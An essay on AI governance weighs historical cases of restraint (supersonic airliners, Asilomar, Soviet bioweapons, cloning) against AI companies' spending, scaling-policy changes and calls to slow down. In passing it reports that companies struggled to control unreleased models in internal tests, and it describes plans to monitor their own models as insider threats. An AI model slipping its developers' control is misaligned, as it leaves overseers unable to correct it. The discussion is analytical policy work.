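Supporters of an American supersonic airliner had warned that if the United States stopped, Europe and the Soviet Union would take the market. Both did build supersonic airliners, but the market turned out to be so small that the United States lost very little by dropping out. Nobody could be certain of that in 1971. The case shows that a country can leave a race while its rivals carry on, but whether it regrets leaving depends on how valuable the technology turns out to be.

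### Biologists pause, and a weapons programme grows

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might create new diseases. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Nobody could enforce the pause, but Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere observed it.

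The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about eight months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments and a few experiments still off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, and began to relax them a few years later as the work continued without causing any known illness.

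The biologists were giving up very little. They worked in small laboratories with modest budgets, they had paused particular experiments rather than a whole field, and they would themselves write the terms for resuming. No company was yet selling a product made with their techniques. Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can stop for a few months without a treaty, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed stopped if the risks had turned out to be real and the work had been worth billions.

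The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, just as the Soviet Union was starting to use the new methods to make them. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviets, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. About a year later it set up Biopreparat, which developed weapons under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

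Only the Soviet leadership could have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. Outsiders had clues but no proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got a detailed account only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and ordered an end to it. The treaty banning such weapons had been signed twenty years earlier. Secrecy helped the programme survive because it kept other countries from objecting and kept Soviet scientists from learning that the American programme they feared no longer existed.

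### Whether people can give up a valuable technology

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) uses the history of restraint to argue against the idea that technology follows a fixed path. She writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and lists about ten that she guesses are valuable but that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, the genetic modification of humans and vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace adds that progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

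Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. She also argues that if superintelligence would probably destroy whoever builds it, it has no economic value and people would build it only by mistake. That is true, but her opponents worry about such mistakes, since builders who disagree about the danger will still expect to make a fortune. Her list of technologies that people slowed down is also uneven. It includes fracking, which some places held back while others got rich from it and American energy production was transformed. But she is arguing that people can slow a technology down, and a thirty-year delay in one country supports that.

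The strongest statement of the opposite view is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Its evidence is that inventions tend to appear as soon as they become possible, often in several places at once. Two men an ocean apart discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for two inventors filed patent papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Civilisations that had no contact with each other also invented many of the same things, including writing and metalworking.

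Barnett and colleagues think nuclear energy was easy to restrain because coal and gas do the same job. They see the real test as a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries went ahead with. They expect AI that can do any job to be even harder to resist, because a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. They accept that human cloning is a "genuine counterexample", but argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it became feasible only about a generation ago.

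Cloning does show restraint without much coordination. After British scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. The United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration, and the United States never passed a federal ban. Even so, there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. There was never a large project to stop, and the early evidence was discouraging, since Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Scientists in China have since cloned monkeys, so biology may not prevent human cloning. The main deterrents seem to have been the danger to the child and widespread disgust, and few people wanted a clone anyway. Barnett and colleagues are right that human cloning is much less tempting than AI.

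Nuclear weapons are a weaker example of technological inevitability than supporters of the idea suggest. In 1942 Germany was at war with the United States and had the same knowledge of physics, but it chose not to make a serious attempt at a bomb. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. Simultaneous inventions are also a biased sample, because they include only technologies that somebody built. And the idea is hard to refute, since its supporters can always say that a technology people have held back wasn't valuable enough, or that its time hasn't come.

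Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, and Barnett's 2023 forecast had also allowed for a pause of more than ten years. The concession matters for superintelligence because someone who wants ten years for safety research can accept their argument that the technology will eventually arrive and still want to delay it.

People may also have more choice about the form of a technology than about whether it arrives. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because the power industry influenced consumers, not because electricity was bound to win. Drago's *Technocalvinism* similarly replies to Mechanize that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. They may be right about markets,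 but governments can change what markets reward.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of the projects that people stopped was making money. Congress could end the airliner by declining to fund it, but AI companies have customers and private investors, so a legislature would have to ban the work to stop it. ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) similarly contrasts AI with the Cold War, when the main prize was military power rather than economic growth. But private investors can withdraw faster than governments. Boeing's refusal to continue alone suggests that a company may drop a project that a government would have kept.

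AI is also easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies stole American designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plutonium plants before its first test in 1949. A thief who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it. A country that builds advanced AI could therefore arm its rivals much sooner, which makes the Manhattan Project a poor precedent for anyone who hopes to keep a long lead.

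More parties would have to agree as well. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic said a real pause would require several companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under rules they could all verify. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks this could be harder than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. But the number of parties isn't the only factor. Far more laboratories could have ignored Berg's letter than can now train a leading AI model, yet the biologists' pause was easier because each of them lost so little by joining.

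AI projects are in one way easier to detect than Biopreparat was, because large data centres show up in satellite photographs. But a photograph can't show what the chips are computing, just as a vaccine plant looked the same from outside whatever it was growing. People inside AI companies are also much less isolated than the scientists at Los Alamos were. Rotblat couldn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving, whereas Jacob Coxon could accuse his former employers in public, and his former colleagues could answer him.

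## Whether AI developers, investors and governments are driven by momentum

Most of the archives on the Manhattan Project and Concorde are open to historians, but nobody outside the AI companies has similar access to their records. The best way to find out what drives the companies is therefore to compare what each explanation predicts with what they have done.

If the pursuit of superintelligence is a justified bet, its builders should be able to name a level of risk at which they would stop, and keep to it even when that is inconvenient. If they are in a collective trap, they should ask for restraint that binds everyone and accept it when someone offers it. They might also drop promises to stop alone, because such promises mostly help their rivals. If momentum is driving the project, the builders should change their justifications while keeping the same plan, and loosen their limits as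 they reach them.

### Spending, debt and contracts

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, much of it in data centres and chips for AI. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January the four companies planned to invest about $640 billion over the year. They now expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027.

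Their other businesses can barely pay for this. Over the past 12 months the four had $62 billion left after investment, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in. Some of the money is borrowed, and in February Google's parent company, Alphabet, sold a 100-year bond. Companies also arrange for others to own the buildings and equipment. Meta is putting up only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two groups of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent once they are finished. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a June deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would raise about $36 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, though nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed.

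The companies have also signed contracts that commit them to spending for years to come. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and owes another $152 billion for leases that haven't started and similar obligations. Anthropic has seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion, of which it can't cancel $441 billion, or 70% (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

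Money a company has already spent on servers is a sunk cost, except for what it could recover by selling or renting them out. Future payments under a contract it can't cancel are much the same, because the company owes them whether or not it builds a stronger model. So the $441 billion isn't in itself a reason for Anthropic to continue.

So far Anthropic's returns give it a good commercial reason to continue. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It reported a loss of about $80 billion, but nearly all of this came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. Without that and other non-cash items, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. For each dollar it spent on computing, it earned less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic, at least, is no longer the unprofitable business that *The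 Week AI Blinked?* (Dayen, 2026) said AI was ten days before these figures came out.

The contracts are based on the assumption that this growth will continue. To earn $2.08 for each dollar of the $441 billion, Anthropic would need about $917 billion in revenue over the life of the contracts. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion per quarter, that would take almost 14 years.

The contracts commit Anthropic to selling a great deal of AI but not to building superintelligence, because it could in principle use the computing capacity to serve customers with its existing models. Its plans go further. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the share prospectus, concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that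 recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". In 2023, the company had said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up the field. The momentum explanation predicts this kind of change, from trying not to accelerate AI to telling investors that the company can't succeed without accelerating it.

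Investors appear to back AI spending when they expect a profit and sell when they begin to doubt it, rather than backing it blindly. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, but Alphabet's overall results were disappointing and its shares fell by almost 13%, their worst day ever (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Microsoft's shares rose after it reported 48% growth in its cloud business and more demand than it could supply. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering ever, passing the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

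They may still be wrong about the profit. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes Apollo's chief economist, who found no payoff so far for American companies outside the technology industry and no sign that AI was raising productivity. If AI companies and their suppliers account for much of one another's revenue, rising sales are weaker evidence that the investment will be profitable. Apollo also helped arrange the chip deal for Anthropic. That isn't necessarily inconsistent with its economist's findings, because a lender can be repaid as long as Anthropic pays its rent, even if AI doesn't transform the economy.

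An investor can also profit from AI without wanting superintelligence. Fitzgerald counted how often each company mentioned superintelligence in its quarterly results and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Both companies justify their spending by the demand for cloud computing. The investment figures therefore show that a great deal of money depends on AI selling well, but not that investors would insist on superintelligence if today's kind of AI were profitable enough.

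### Safety limits that moved

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). The company promised not to train more powerful models unless its safety measures were good enough for them. This was the closest the industry came to the stopping condition that a justified bet requires, and other companies copied parts of the policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to stop on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A company in a collective trap would reason this way. But Anthropic also had rivals when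 it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 its models were much closer to the danger the promise was about, and keeping the promise would have meant giving up far more revenue.

Anthropic had made a smaller change of this kind in May 2025. Eight days before first applying its stricter security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle its models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed this out at the time. The change may have been sensible, since it is very hard to protect a model from the people who work on it every day. But Anthropic could have discovered that difficulty at any point in the previous two years, and it changed the standard only when it was about to apply.

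The most important test came on 10 November, nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. One way to meet the threshold is for capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

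Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared this with Anthropic's earlier filings. On 26 October the company had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. In August it had estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two. When METR checked the private version of that estimate, it calculated a factor of 1.97 and thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

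Anthropic deserves credit for announcing this at all. It could have waited for measurements and, as a company about to sell shares, had some reason to. However, the announcement obliges it to do fairly little. Under the policy, Anthropic is to record critical work on AI development, use AI to look for threats from insiders (including its own models), do ambitious research on security, test its models more systematically and publish reports for outsiders to review. These measures are useful, but none requires it to slow down.

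The 2024 version of the policy had a similar threshold, also defined as two years' progress in one, but reaching it had much stricter consequences. Anthropic would have needed security good enough to stop theft by foreign states, and it had promised to delay stronger training runs until it had the security that a threshold required. Anthropic therefore kept roughly the same definition of danger but weakened its response, nine months before it reached the threshold. The momentum explanation predicts this change, but so does the trap explanation, because Anthropic's stated reason was that its rivals had made no such promise.

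The February policy kept one condition under which Anthropic would pause even if its competitors did not. According to *Time*, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By late November there was a good case that both were true. Mowshowitz had put Anthropic's new model slightly ahead of OpenAI's on one widely used index and level on another, and Amodei was arguing in public that AI was advancing too fast. Anthropic then briefly delayed training its next model. If it did so because of the policy, it kept to a limit it had set for itself when that limit applied.

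Other developers wrote exceptions into their policies earlier. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce publicly that it was relaxing the requirements. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had said its safety measures would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted similar ones. Each of the three leading developers now says, in some form, that its safety measures depend partly on what other developers do. If all three act on these statements, one company with weak safeguards could cause them all to lower their standards.

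### Calls to slow down and what followed

In July 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei and the chief scientists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, so the people in charge of the race were asking for help in slowing it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that the world was in "a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. But *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the tools to slow down later and required nothing of the companies. John Schulman, who also signed, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved, which would have been a more demanding commitment.

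Amodei's essay in September proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access so they could check its safety promises and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law stood in the way, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators this access. Amodei said the steps needn't happen strictly in order, and that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

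Martin finds it remarkable that the leaders of the other three top companies, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, supported the idea within 24 hours. Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering, which Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, now expects next year. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and earlier in September 2026 he was among those talking about the arrival of AGI, as Curi and colleagues report.

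The American government had rejected a pause just before the essay, when Bessent said that China wouldn't pause. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said. Since then, the government has only signed its voluntary accord with the companies and set up the hotline with China. So no government has yet offered the companies a binding agreement, which a trapped company should accept.

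Meanwhile the companies continued to release stronger models. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra nine days before Amodei's essay. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models. Google's was the company's fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Amodei hadn't asked anyone to stop releasing models, so this doesn't contradict his proposal, but ten weeks of public agreement among the leading companies had produced no visible slowdown.

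The developers have taken some smaller steps. OpenAI has accepted outside evaluators whom Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded". He had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would do nothing beyond its own evaluators unless the whole industry did the same. A month later Anthropic went further, with the six-week delay and its 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei set out a five-part plan for legislation at the same time. Anthropic could have kept waiting for the rest of the industry, so these steps suggest that it wanted more than the appearance of restraint.

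### Sincerity and self-interest

The calls for restraint may be sincere requests for help from people in a trap. Martin, who thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, takes the calls largely at face value. The companies' leaders also said things that were bad for business. AI shares fell after the September statements, and OpenAI postponed an offering that could have raised tens of billions of dollars.

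Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says but puts his commercial ambitions first. As evidence, he points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci also made an argument about the companies' self-interest in a *New York Times* essay in December.

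Karpf objects in most detail to the outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf doubts that evaluators could stay independent if they worked beside Anthropic's staff, did similar work and earned much less, since many would apply for jobs there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

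In November, two weeks before Anthropic's share offering, METR said publicly that the company's August report had understated how much progress was speeding up. A captured auditor would be unlikely to do that. But Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could see, and although METR can embarrass the company, it can't compel it to do anything. Karpf is right that, without a law, METR's check on Anthropic depends on the company's consent.

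Anthropic can't easily blame its shareholders if it fails to show restraint. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. New shareholders can't vote Amodei out for slowing down, though they can sell their shares. The commercial pressure on him comes mainly from contracts his company chose to sign and from the need to stay ahead of competitors.

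Political spending is better evidence of what people want than public statements are, because it shows what they will pay for. Alex Bores, the legislator who accused technology companies of saying one thing and lobbying for another, sponsored an AI safety law in New York. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI, then spent money against him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was personally one of the group's main donors. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On this evidence, Anthropic's requests for regulation look more sincere than OpenAI's, though a donor may oppose one kind of law and still want another.

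On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise that Anthropic had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, Steven Pinker, who thinks fears of a takeover are confused, and some people who want AI to develop faster. They can agree that Anthropic's words don't match its actions and still disagree about which it should change. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic has lost trust among very different groups, but weaker evidence about its motives, because a company trapped in the race would also build what it warns against.

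Employees are divided too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources about debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and both companies have had trouble controlling such models in internal tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The sources chose to speak to a reporter, so they may be more worried than their colleagues.

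Staff are also discussing whether the companies should keep future models for internal use. That would protect customers from a dangerous model, but Anthropic says that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company. It would also remove much of the reason for building the model, because nobody outside could use it to cure diseases and the company wouldn't earn anything from it directly, though it could still help to build the next model. If a company kept its best models to itself for years and used them mainly to build stronger ones, it would be hard to explain this by the benefits it had promised.

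### Which observations separate the explanations

As with the Hugging Face attack, an observation is evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a justified bet, a trap and momentum are equally likely to be the main cause. She thinks a company making a justified bet would have a 20% chance of dropping a promise to stop even if its competitors continued, and that the chance would be 80% in either of the other cases. After Anthropic's decision in February, her probability for a justified bet falls from 33% to 11%, and her probabilities for a trap and for momentum each rise to 44%. The decision is strong evidence against a justified bet, but it doesn't help her tell whether the cause is a trap or momentum.

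The table applies the same reasoning to the rest of the record. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Observation | Justified bet | Trap | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grows while demand exceeds supply | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Companies release new models after asking for a slowdown | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Anthropic weakens the response to a threshold before reaching it | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
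| Rival chief executives endorse joint restraint within a day | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| Self-improvement becomes the centre of the business plan | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| OpenAI postpones its share offering | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Anthropic delays training without waiting for rivals | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The amount of money spent, which critics cite most often, is the least useful evidence of what drives AI companies, because a company would invest heavily whether it expected a profit, feared a rival or couldn't bring itself to stop. Chief executives' statements are only slightly more useful, because an executive risks very little by endorsing a restraint that nobody can yet impose.

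The two delays are more informative because the companies gave something up by waiting, and they are evidence against the claim that the companies can't stop. But both delays are small. Six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that is ahead and has more than $100 billion in cash. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to wait, since its main rival was about to sell a record number of shares to the same investors. A delay of a year would be much stronger evidence.

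A real offer of joint restraint would be the best way to tell whether the companies are in a trap or driven by momentum, but they haven't had one. Suppose Congress considered making every developer observe Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research. A company in a trap should support the rule even if the details were inconvenient, while a company driven by momentum would find reasons to reject this rule and then the next one. Before Congress acts, the companies could ask the antitrust authorities to approve a joint limit, or publish the terms on which they would accept one.

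Governments fit the trap explanation less well than the companies do. A government that raced only because it feared its rival would have every reason to propose a verifiable agreement and see how the rival responded. The Trump administration has mostly argued that the United States must win, and has given economic reasons that would remain if China dropped out. Its officials may think the danger is small, in which case racing fits their beliefs. But momentum seems to be growing in government too. Martin thinks decisions that hurt the AI companies commercially would probably affect the whole American economy. An administration that became convinced of the danger might therefore have to risk a recession to act on it, and every new data centre makes that decision harder.
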